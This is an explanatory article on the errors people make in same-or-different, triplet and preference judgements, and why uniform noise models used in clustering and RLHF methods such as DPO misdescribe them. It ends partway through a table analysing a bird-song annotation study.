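# Human errors in pairwise and relative judgements, and why uniform noise models misdescribe them

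## The questions people are asked and what counts as an error

A comparative judgement is a person's answer to a question about how items relate to one another, such as whether two photographs show the same person, which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Cognitive scientists collect these answers to study how people organise concepts. Computer scientists collect them as training data, partly because comparing is often easier than the alternatives. For example, many people who could not write a good poem can pick the better of two.

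The mistakes in people's answers follow patterns. People fall back on "don't know", confuse some answers far more often than others, and make more mistakes on particular pairs. Yet many learning methods that use these answers assume that every answer has the same fixed probability of being wrong, which is called uniform noise. Seeing where that assumption fails requires knowing what the questions are and what counts as a wrong answer, which is easy to state for some questions and still disputed for others.

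### Same or different

A pairwise question is whether two items belong to the same group. Users of Google Photos get this question when the program suggests merging two sets of pictures that it has sorted by face. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups* lists the permitted answers as Same, Different and Not sure. Researchers call Same a must-link answer, because an algorithm puts the two items in one group, and Different a cannot-link answer, because the algorithm keeps them apart.

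For two items whose true groups are y₁ and y₂, must-link is correct if y₁ = y₂, and cannot-link is correct if y₁ ≠ y₂. These are the only two cases, so "not sure" is never correct, even when the person answering is unsure.

Such answers help with clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled items into groups. *Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (2023), a survey of the field, describes must-link and cannot-link constraints as the most studied kind of background knowledge that people supply. Such answers also help to find duplicate records, a task called entity resolution. Software settles most of the record pairs and leaves the hard ones to people. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues describe reviewers who decide the pairs that the matching program could not.

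Data from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists from many countries, show how hard this can be. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, released 755,540 labelled pairs from its work. Analysts judged about two-thirds directly, and the rest followed automatically from those judgements. One pair consists of two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The older matching software scored them 0.98, close to a certain match, but they have different fathers and identity numbers.

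The rule can only be applied once someone has defined what a group is. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example with restaurant records where each group stands for one physical location, so a Sakura Sushi in Portland and a Sakura Sushi in Seattle are a cannot-link pair. If the groups stood for brands, the same two records would be a must-link pair. A reviewer using the wrong definition will give answers that look careless but result from the misunderstanding.

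### Closer to which?

In a relative question, or triplet, people judge whether one item is more similar to a second item than to a third. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used a collection of such questions about words. In one, raters had to choose whether "rat" or "meow" was closer in meaning to "cat", and most picked "meow".

Where groups exist, a third answer becomes necessary. Pei, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Discriminative Clustering with Relative Constraints*, state the rule for three items with true groups y₁, y₂ and y₃:

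- "yes" is correct if y₁ = y₂ and y₁ ≠ y₃;
- "no" is correct if y₁ = y₃ and y₁ ≠ y₂;
- "don't know" is correct in every other case.

In the other cases, all three items come from one group, or from three different groups, or the second and third share a group that the first does not belong to. The groups then give no reason to place the first item nearer to either of the others, so "don't know" is correct. If there are K groups of equal size and the items are drawn at random, the share of such triplets is 1 − 2(K − 1)/K², which is half with two groups and 78% with eight.

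A "don't know" to a relative question can be warranted, meaning that no correct yes or no exists, or unwarranted, meaning that one exists and the person did not give it. Warranted "don't know" answers carry information, which earlier methods lost by dropping those triplets. Formulas derived by Pei and colleagues show that, with two equal groups and error-free answers, one triplet yields an average of 1.5 bits about which group each item belongs to. Discarding the "don't know" answers reduces this to 1 bit, the same as for a single pairwise question.

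The "cat" question has no such rule. If the groups were "animals" and "sounds", the right answer would be "rat", and if one group were for everything to do with cats, it would be "meow", but the task didn't specify which kind of similarity to use. Linhardt and colleagues could therefore only measure agreement, and individual raters' choices matched the majority's 82% of the time on average. The data give no basis for calling the other 18% errors.

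### Which is better?

A preference question asks people to compare two outputs, usually two replies to the same request. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better.

The permitted answers vary by project. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. It also describes an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which has no midpoint, so the rater must favour one answer. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote on anonymous pairs of chatbot replies, voters may also call a tie or reject both.

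Much of this detail is lost before any learning begins. Anthropic reduced its eight points to a binary signal. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of 128,287 such votes, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a joint rejection as 0, so a vote that both replies were useless is recorded the same way as a vote for the other reply. In the rating systems that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes, a draw pulls the two models' ratings towards each other, as though the voter had judged the models equal.

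Developers mainly use preference labels to train a reward model, a program that scores outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI systems now also supply some of the labels, and according to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

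The standard link between labels and scores, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as canonical, is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

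The scores in this formula summarise what people chose, so they cannot be used as an independent check on whether people chose well. Choosing the reply with the lower score does not by itself show that someone made a mistake.

### Reading a table of errors

Where a truth rule exists, a confusion matrix can compare people's answers with the true ones. In the invented example below, users judged 1,000 pairs of photographs, 100 of which showed the same person.

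| True answer | "Same" | "Different" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Different people | 45 | 810 | 45 | 900 |

Each row gives the error rates for one true answer. When the pair showed the same person, users answered correctly 70% of the time, wrongly said "different" 10% of the time and said "not sure" 20% of the time. When it showed different people, they answered correctly 90% of the time, wrongly said "same" 5% of the time and said "not sure" 5% of the time.

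Each column shows how often a given answer was right, which can differ greatly from the rates in the rows. Of the 115 "same" answers, only 70 (61%) were right, while 810 of the 820 "different" answers (almost 99%) were. Users said "same" about only 5% of the pairs of strangers, but there were nine times as many of these pairs as pairs of the same person, so these errors made up 45 of the 115 "same" answers. The reliability of an answer therefore depends on how common each true answer is, and the same users with the same error rates would produce different columns on a set of photographs with a different mix of pairs.

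The "not sure" answers are also informative. Same-person pairs make up 10% of the whole table but 31% of the "not sure" column, so a learner that discards these answers loses some evidence that the pair belongs together.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives three definitions of how errors of this sort can arise in labels generally. They also apply to comparisons if "label" means the answer to the question.

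Uniform error means every answer has the same probability of being wrong, whatever the correct answer is, and all the wrong answers are equally likely. With three permitted answers and a 20% error rate, people would give the correct answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) uses the other common name, symmetric noise. Pei and colleagues assumed uniform error in their clustering method, then found that six people who compared bird-song recordings did not err that way.

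Class-conditional error means that the probability of each wrong answer depends only on the true answer. These probabilities may differ between rows and between the wrong answers within a row. The invented table differs from the uniform pattern in both ways. The failure rate is 30% in one row and 10% in the other, and in the first row users passed twice as often as they gave the wrong verdict. Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities that fully describe a class-conditional process.

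With instance-dependent error, the probability of a mistake also depends on the particular items shown. Islam and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, judged by image classifiers rather than people. As speckle thickens the strokes of a 4, the gap at the top closes and the digit starts to look like a 9, so the cause of the mistake is visible in the image. A confusion matrix averages over such causes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 same-person pairs set a childhood photograph beside an adult one, and that all ten wrong "different" answers fell on those 20. The true error rate would be 50% for these pairs and zero for the rest, but the table would give 10% for all 100.

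### Errors without an answer key

With group labels, an error is an answer that disagrees with the truth rule. But the labels may be unreliable. Smith and colleagues note that their analysts judged on incomplete evidence, so when a program disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Still, two records either describe the same man or they don't, and better evidence would bring the analysts closer to the right answer.

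It is much less clear that preferences work like this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined the individual answers in two datasets where several people had compared the same replies. They set aside cases in which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the better reply in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. The team judged that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an unclear request. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

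The researchers got those shares by sorting fairly small samples themselves, and they agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The examples are still persuasive. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply spent 356 words on factors to consider and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who picks the long reply has not obviously made an error.

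Whether an annotator's choice can be an error depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, which developers seldom spell out.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Picking the long reply is an error if the designers would have picked the short one, and they may overrule the annotator without further argument. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

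When judgements are used as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine. An error is then a departure from the fact, and the designers can make it too. The evidence may also be about what a community thinks, for instance about offensive language. If the question is "Would most people find this offensive?", the answer is an estimate and can be wrong. If a representative sample reports its own reactions, no sincere answer is an error. For example, if 40% of users prefer long replies about necklaces, the 40% of annotators who choose the long one are reporting accurately. Errors then come from sampling, when the annotators differ from the people they are supposed to represent.

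In the authority role, annotators decide the matter themselves. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, which has standing because its members are chosen to be representative and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Choosing the long reply is not an error, because no correct answer existed before the vote. Annotators can still err by clicking the wrong button, misreading the question, or giving a verdict that no reasonable reading of "harmful" would support. Coyne recommends this role for questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

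Each role needs different quality checks. Test questions with answers written by the designers suit extension. Measuring agreement between annotators suits both extension and evidence about facts, since people who track the same standard should converge. Coyne advises against both checks for community views or authority, because disagreement is part of what the designers want to record there, and filtering out dissenters would remove it. Whether a confusion matrix can be used also depends on the role, because its rows need true answers, which the designers can supply under extension but nobody has under authority.

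Real projects mix the roles. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this wording does not make clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Annotators will differ in which they apply. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement common in preference data, but does not test the idea. Coyne proposes splitting the task, with separate questions, annotators and checks for qualities such as factual accuracy, offensiveness and style.

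## What a uniform error rate assumes and what it guarantees

The standard uniform noise model for same-group questions comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers call the source of the answers an oracle. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) considers n items that belong to k unknown groups. An algorithm picks two items and asks whether they belong to the same group, and the oracle answers wrongly with probability p < 1/2. The oracle always answers yes or no, and it repeats its first answer if asked about the same pair again. The aim is to find the groups with as few questions as possible, since each question costs money when paid crowd workers supply the answers.

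For preference labels, the standard version is a fixed flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that a person truly prefers one of two replies and that the dataset records the opposite with a fixed probability e, again below 1/2. Because a flip is defined relative to the person's own preference, the model makes sense even for the gold or silver necklace, where neither reply is objectively better.

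*Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (Perrot, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2020) also gives every triplet comparison the same chance of being reversed, and it does not allow a "don't know" answer.

### Three assumptions in one number

A single rate combines three assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

One assumption is that the error rate is the same for every true answer. This is false for both the invented table of photograph judgements and the bird-song comparisons. The assumption is less of a problem for preferences between two replies, provided that the replies appear in random order, because "the first is better" and "the second is better" are then interchangeable.

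Another assumption is that the rate is the same for all items, so that a blurred photograph causes no more mistakes than a sharp one. The preference version does allow for some differences in difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry model already treats people's choices as less predictable when two replies have similar scores, and the fixed flip rate is added to that.

The last assumption is independence, meaning that a mistake on one question does not make a mistake on another more likely. A user who mistakes two brothers for the same man will probably say "same" about many pairs of their photographs, and those errors have one cause. In Mazumdar and Saha's model, repeating a question that was answered wrongly gives the same wrong answer, but errors on different pairs are still independent.

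### What clustering theory obtains

If errors are independent, an algorithm can combine many unreliable answers into a reliable conclusion. Suppose p is 0.2 and 21 members of a group are already known. The algorithm collects an answer on whether a new item belongs with each of them and follows the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least 11 of the 21 answers are wrong, which happens about one time in a thousand.

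Mazumdar and Saha build their main algorithm on this idea. It first queries the oracle about every pair in a small sample and searches for a set of items that the oracle mostly places together. A large enough set is almost certainly part of a real group. The algorithm then adds other items by majority vote, and enlarges the sample when an item fits no known group.

With high probability, this finds every group above a minimum size after a number of questions that grows like

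nk log n / (1 − 2p)².

The factor k arises because a new item may have to be compared with every group. Mazumdar and Saha also prove that when p is close to 1/2, no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about nk / (1 − 2p)² questions, so their algorithm is within a factor of log n of the best possible.

The search for the first large set is slow, however, and they give reasons to doubt that a fast method exists. Their faster algorithm needs more questions, about nk² log n / (1 − 2p)⁴. The price of errors therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on p:

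| Error rate p | 1/(1 − 2p)² | 1/(1 − 2p)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 625 |

*Clustering with a faulty oracle* (Larsen, Mitzenmacher and Tsourakakis, 2020) gives an algorithm that avoids most of this overhead when there are two groups. To decide whether two items belong together, the algorithm compares each of them with the same third item. Matching answers count as a vote for "same", and differing answers as a vote for "different". A vote is right when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time at p = 0.2. With enough third items, the majority vote is very likely right. The algorithm does this only for a small starting set and then adds the remaining items by majority. It is fast, and unless p is very close to 1/2, it needs only about n log n / (1 − 2p)² questions.

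For triplets, Perrot and colleagues show that about n(log n)² random comparisons are enough when the number of groups is fixed, although the number of possible triplets grows as n³.

These results describe how the number of questions grows, and they leave out constants that can be large. With ten groups and p = 0.2, the bound in Mazumdar and Saha's proof exceeds the number of pairs until the collection reaches roughly 58,000 items. They did not try to find the smallest constants, and the algorithm may need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee savings on a small collection.

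The guarantee also excludes very small groups. Suppose an algorithm has sorted all but three items and has determined that item 2 belongs with either item 1 or item 3, with the other left on its own. The only useful questions are whether item 2 belongs with item 1 and whether it belongs with item 3, and repeating them yields nothing new. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the best guess is wrong with probability p, however many other questions the algorithm asks. The guarantee therefore covers only groups with at least some multiple of log n / (1 − 2p)² members.

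### Flips shrink majorities but do not reverse them

With preferences, a short derivation shows what uniform flips do. Let s be the true probability that people prefer reply A to reply B, and let q be the probability that the dataset records A as the winner. A recorded win for A is either a real preference for A that stayed as it was or a real preference for B that flipped. So

q = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s) = (1 − 2e)s + e.

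Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(s − 1/2).

When e is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so q and s are always on the same side of 1/2. If 70% of people prefer A and e is 0.1, then 66% of the labels favour A, which is a smaller majority for the same reply.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model mostly needs to score replies in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good ones. Wrong gaps between the scores don't change which of several replies is picked as best. But reinforcement learning usually balances the score against staying close to the starting model, so the size of the gaps affects how far training moves the model.

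Smaller majorities also take more labels to detect. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, learning from labels flipped at rate e takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as learning from clean ones, the same factor as in the clustering bounds. This is 1.6 times the data at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

### Why the scores can still go wrong

The recorded share q cannot exceed 1 − e, however good A is. The Bradley–Terry model sets the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), so flips cap this difference at ln((1 − e)/e), which is about 2.2 when e is 0.1. Large differences shrink more than small ones, and the shrunken differences no longer add up. With the same e, if A is two points better than B, and B two points better than C, the recorded log-odds are 1.42 for each of these pairs and 2.05 for A against C. No set of scores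 fits all three values, because under the model the log-odds for A against C must equal the sum of the other two, 2.83.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the Bradley–Terry scores closest to the recorded preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, changing how often each pair of replies is compared can change the scores.

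Uniform errors can even change the order of the replies. Take four replies with true scores A = 4, B = 3, C = 1.5 and D = 0, and a flip rate of 0.1. Suppose raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. In the fit, the four-point difference between A and D shrinks to 2.05, and the two 1.5-point differences shrink to 1.12 each, which puts B 2.24 above D. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although A is a full point better. This happens even with unlimited labels and a correct majority on every compared pair. If raters had compared all the pairs equally often, the fit would have kept the correct order, because it then ranks replies by the share of comparisons they win.

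Real preference data are uneven. Sun and colleagues point out that a reply typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to estimate the reply's score from features it shares with other replies. This could reduce or worsen the distortion, depending on the features and on which replies people compare.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives some evidence that a model can predict well even when it fits the data badly. Elo, the rating system used in chess, is in effect a running estimate of Bradley–Terry scores. Data from most of the games in the study departed considerably from the Bradley–Terry model, but Elo still often predicted results better than more complicated systems designed for such departures. A major reason was that the complicated systems had too few matches to learn from. However, predicting matches is an easier test than training a language model to seek high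 scores.

Another answer is to include the flips in the model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early study that used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the flip rate is 5%. They made this assumption because people sometimes slip even when one clip is obviously better, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts that such errors vanish as the difference grows. If the assumed rate is correct, this removes the distortion, because the model then expects a four-point difference to appear as a smaller one. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and estimates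 the rate from data instead.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two widely discussed corrections apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely it has become since training began. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two replies into m, the probability that the recorded winner is the better reply. Training on each label then makes the recorded winner more likely and the loser less likely, with a strength proportional to 1 − m.

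A label that contradicts the model has a much larger effect than one that agrees with it. If the model is 95% sure of the right answer, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one 0.95.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Mitchell, splits each label into a vote of 1 − e for the recorded winner and e for the loser. This lowers the weight to 1 − m − e. At e = 0.1, the weight is zero when m is 0.9 and negative when m is higher, so training on the label then reduces the model's confidence in the recorded winner.

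Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the vote for the loser and rescales the result. The weight rises to 1 − m + e/(1 − 2e), which at e = 0.1 is 0.125 more than in ordinary DPO. It may seem odd to give unreliable labels more weight, but the average works out. Suppose everyone prefers A, and the model gives A a probability m of being better. Nine labels in ten are correct and push towards A with weight 1.125 − m. The tenth is flipped and pushes away from A with weight m + 0.125. On average the push is

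0.9(1.125 − m) − 0.1(m + 0.125) = 1 − m,

exactly what clean labels would give.

The next table compares the three methods at e = 0.1. The last column gives the probability for A that training settles on when 90% of people truly prefer A and labels are plentiful.

| Method | Weight of a label | At m = 0.5 | At m = 0.95 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − m | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 1 − m − e | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
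| rDPO | 1 − m + e/(1 − 2e) | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

Only rDPO recovers the true 90% majority. The flips reduce it to 82%, and cDPO reduces it further, to 76%. cDPO's reduction may stop a model from fitting individual wrong labels too closely, but it does not undo the flips. However, rDPO gives more weight to flipped labels as well as correct ones, and its weight never falls to zero, so training keeps pushing on labels the model already predicts.

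Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrections by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, which were scored by a sentiment classifier. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the robust correction (rDPO) averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the conservative correction (cDPO) 0.83. The conservative correction did help when they trained a separate reward model, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

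This supports the mathematics, but the researchers themselves made the errors uniform, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections suit human mistakes. Their test on dialogue data is more relevant to that question. With e set to 0.1, rDPO improved the win rate of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. Their theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice they choose it by trying several values on held-out data.

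### Why researchers use one rate

Many researchers who use a uniform rate know that it is a simplification. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that annotators' errors surely depend on what they are reading, and propose flip rates that vary with the replies. But a single rate is easier to estimate. Mazumdar and Saha note that a small sample of crowd answers is often enough to estimate p roughly. The table of photograph judgements has four probabilities to estimate, and some of its cells contain few answers.

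A single rate also makes theorems easier to prove. Mazumdar and Saha first state their problem with different error rates for pairs that belong together and pairs that do not. Their lower bound on the number of questions covers this case, but they designed their algorithms for equal rates. They left efficient algorithms for unequal rates to later work.

Uniform errors are easy to simulate. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, replaces human raters with programs that have access to the true reward and flip answers with a fixed probability. Researchers can then repeat an experiment at several error rates and measure how much each one harms learning, which would be slow and expensive with people.

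Ordinary training software now offers methods that assume a uniform error rate. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers rDPO, which uses one flip probability, at least 0 and below 0.5, for the whole dataset. A PyTorch training library includes cDPO, which also has one setting for the whole dataset.

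## A study of bird-song comparisons, answer by answer

Pei and colleagues built a clustering method that assumes a single error rate, then counted the mistakes six people made when answering its questions. Their results let us compare the assumption directly with the answers and see how well a method can perform when its noise model is wrong. Oregon State University's *Active Learning for Exploratory Clustering* describes the wider project, which looked for kinds of input that are informative and easy to get from people who are not experts in data analysis. Recordings of wild birds were one of its applications.

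### How the method uses an answer

The method, Discriminative Clustering with Relative Constraints (DCRC), learns from triplets, including those answered "don't know". Its main component is a classifier that uses an item's measured features to compute the probability that the item belongs to each group. The classifier learns the groups from the features and the answers, without any group labels.

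Pei and colleagues assume uniform errors at a rate e, so the groups of the three items fix the probability of each answer:

| Groups of the three items | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second together, third apart | 1 − e | e/2 | e/2 |
| First and third together, second apart | e/2 | 1 − e | e/2 |
| Any other case | e/2 | e/2 | 1 − e |

The program trains a classifier to make the recorded answers probable. Training also favours confident predictions about items that appear in no triplet, which pushes the boundaries between groups into gaps in the data, and it can favour groups of similar size. The program alternates between estimating the groups of the items in the triplets, using their features and the answers, and refitting the classifier to those estimates.

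The error rate matters when the program estimates an item's group. For each group k, it computes

q(k) ∝ p(k) × α^F(k), where α = 2(1 − e)/e,

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here p(k) is the classifier's probability that the item belongs to k. To get F(k), the program takes every triplet that includes the item and adds up the probabilities that the recorded answers would be correct if the item were in k. The weight α is 1 − e divided by e/2, so it measures how much more likely a person is to give an answer when it is correct than when it is wrong.

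Suppose the classifier gives a sound clip a 30% chance of belonging to group A and a 70% chance of belonging to B. Someone is then asked whether the clip is more similar to a second clip, known to be in A, than to a third, known to be in B, and answers "yes". This answer is correct if the clip belongs to A and wrong if it belongs to B, so it multiplies the odds on A by α. If e is 0.15, α is 11.3 and the chance of A rises to 83%. If e is 0.05, α is 38 and the chance rises to 94%.

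At e = 2/3, α is 1 and the answers have no effect, because someone who picks among three answers at random is wrong two-thirds of the time. At e = 0, α is infinite and the answers override the features. Pei and colleagues found that e = 0.05 generally produced better clusters than e = 0, even on answers that contained no errors, because with e = 0 the classifier fitted the few items in the triplets too closely.

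### What a "don't know" adds

The information in a "don't know" is easiest to see when there are only two groups. Three items can then be assigned to the groups in eight ways. "Yes" is correct in two of these, "no" in another two, and "don't know" in the remaining four. In all four, the second and third items share a group, so a correct "don't know" is equivalent to a must-link answer about those two items. It rules out half of the possibilities and so gives 1 bit of information. A correct "yes" or "no" leaves only two of the eight, which gives 2 bits.

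Warranted "don't know" answers become more common as the number of groups grows, but each one is less informative. With eight equal groups, such an answer rules out only 112 of the 512 possible arrangements.

Pei and colleagues first tested DCRC on eight datasets with between 2 and 13 groups, using error-free answers derived from the true groups. Including the "don't know" answers improved the clusters substantially, especially when there were many groups. They attribute this to the growing share of "don't know" answers. By their formulas, however, the information these answers contribute per triplet falls from 0.5 bits with two equal groups to 0.19 bits with thirteen. "Yes" and "no" answers also contribute less, falling from 1 bit to 0.54, while assigning each item to a group takes more information. "Don't know" answers may help most with many groups because the program has little other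 evidence in those cases.

### What six novices answered

Birds of one species can sing several patterns, and the researchers wanted each pattern to have its own group. They picked out typical examples, used software to find similar segments in the recordings, and checked and edited the groups by hand. This produced 2,601 segments in 14 groups. These groups serve as the correct answers, so an error here means a disagreement with the researchers.

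The six participants had no experience with such data. After a short tutorial, they judged randomly chosen segments, which they saw as spectrograms, pictures of how the pitch of a sound changes over time. Each person answered 150 triplets and 225 pairs, so each task involved 450 views of a segment. Half did the triplets first, and half did the pairs first.

The next table gives the average number of triplet answers per person, with percentages of each row in brackets.

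| True answer | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18.50 (78.2%) | 0.33 (1.4%) | 4.83 (20.4%) | 23.67 |
| No | 0.33 (1.6%) | 16.50 (77.3%) | 4.50 (21.1%) | 21.33 |
| Don't know | 3.50 (3.3%) | 3.00 (2.9%) | 98.50 (93.8%) | 105.00 |

People almost never confused "yes" with "no". Multiplying the averages by six gives 270 triplets with a definite correct answer. The participants answered 210 of them correctly, said "don't know" to 56 and gave the opposite answer to only 4. They also gave a definite answer to 39 of the 630 triplets for which "don't know" was correct.

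The participants said "don't know" 647 times, only 17 more than was warranted, because the 56 unwarranted "don't know" answers and the 39 missing ones nearly cancel out. These errors are therefore barely visible in the overall abstention rate and can be seen only in the separate rows.

Pei and colleagues suggest that people in doubt are more comfortable abstaining than committing to an answer. The counts fit this explanation, but they also fit people noticing that "don't know" was correct for 70% of the triplets and choosing it as the best guess when they could not decide.

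For pairs, the participants had to choose between must-link and cannot-link:

| True answer | "Must-link" | "Cannot-link" | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-link | 42.50 | 9.67 | 52.17 | 18.5% |
| Cannot-link | 10.83 | 162.00 | 172.83 | 6.3% |

The researchers describe the two kinds of confusion as similar, which is true of the counts (9.67 and 10.83) but not of the rates, because there were more than three times as many cannot-link pairs as must-link pairs. The participants missed 18.5% of the true must-links but misread only 6.3% of the true cannot-links. This difference would be expected if they required a close resemblance before answering "same".

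Must-link answers were also wrong more often, about 20% of the time compared with 6% for cannot-link answers. A program that merged two segments after every must-link answer would make a mistake about one time in five, even though the participants judged 91% of all pairs correctly.

These rates depend on the groups being uneven in size. If the 14 groups had been equal, 7% of random pairs would have been must-links, but in the study 23% were, so a few song patterns must have made up much of the data. With equal groups and the same error rates in each row, about half of the must-link answers would have been wrong.

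### Were triplets easier than pairs?

Pei and colleagues chose triplets partly because psychological research suggests that people compare things more reliably than they judge them in isolation. The overall results do not show this advantage, as participants answered 89% of the triplets correctly and 91% of the pairs. The researchers suspect that the large number of "don't know" triplets is responsible, but participants answered 94% of those correctly, compared with 78% of the triplets that had a definite answer.

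The researchers also point out that people confused "yes" and "no" much less than must-link and cannot-link, and they credit the "don't know" option. That is plausible, since when participants gave a definite answer to a triplet that had one, they were right 210 times out of 214. But the triplets had both a "don't know" option and a third segment for comparison, and the pairs had neither, so either difference could have prevented the confusions. Offering "don't know" for the pairs as well would have helped to separate the two effects.

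Pei, Fern and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Clustering with Pairwise and Relative Constraints*, later brought both kinds of question into a single framework.

### How far the answers were from uniform

The six participants gave 99 wrong answers to 900 triplets, so the single error rate that fits best is 11%. The table below shows the actual totals, with the totals predicted by a uniform 11% rate in brackets.

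| True answer | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 111 (126) | 2 (8) | 29 (8) |
| No | 2 (7) | 99 (114) | 27 (7) |
| Don't know | 21 (35) | 18 (35) | 591 (561) |

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether chance could explain the differences. It compares how probable the 900 answers are under the uniform model and under a model in which every row has its own probabilities. The second model always fits at least as well, because it has six adjustable numbers instead of one. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If errors were uniform and independent, the statistic would average about 5, because the second model has five more adjustable numbers, and would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty.

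For these answers, the statistic is 99. About 45 comes from the different error rates in the three rows, and the other 54 from the unequal split between the wrong answers within rows. The uniform noise model is therefore wrong in two ways, and giving each true answer its own error rate would fix only one of them. A similar test of whether both kinds of pair had the same error rate gives a statistic of 38, when chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 one time in twenty.

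These calculations treat the answers as independent, which they probably are not. Someone who cannot tell two song patterns apart may make the same mistake whenever those patterns meet, and with only 14 patterns this can happen often. Correlated mistakes inflate the statistic. Still, the triplet result would fall below 11.1 only if the correlation were so strong that the 900 answers were worth only about 100 independent ones.

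Differences in carelessness would not explain the result either. If each participant had a different error rate but was equally likely to give either wrong answer, the combined table would still look roughly uniform, because everyone judged randomly chosen triplets.

The test is therefore good evidence about these six people, but weak evidence about how common the pattern is among others. Pei and colleagues published only averages, so two or three participants may have given most of the unwarranted "don't know" answers. The averages also don't show which song patterns people mixed up. Some songs may have caused many errors and others hardly any, in which case even a model with a separate error rate for each true answer would be too simple.

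### What the single weight gets wrong

In the clustering test with these answers, Pei and colleagues set e to 0.15. DCRC then treats every answer as 11.3 times as likely when it is correct as when it is wrong. The participants' actual rates give very different values:

| Answer given | Compared with | How many times as likely when correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | True answer is "no" | 50 |
| "Yes" | True answer is "don't know" | 23 |
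| "No" | True answer is "yes" | 55 |
| "No" | True answer is "don't know" | 27 |
| "Don't know" | True answer is "yes" | 4.6 |
| "Don't know" | True answer is "no" | 4.4 |

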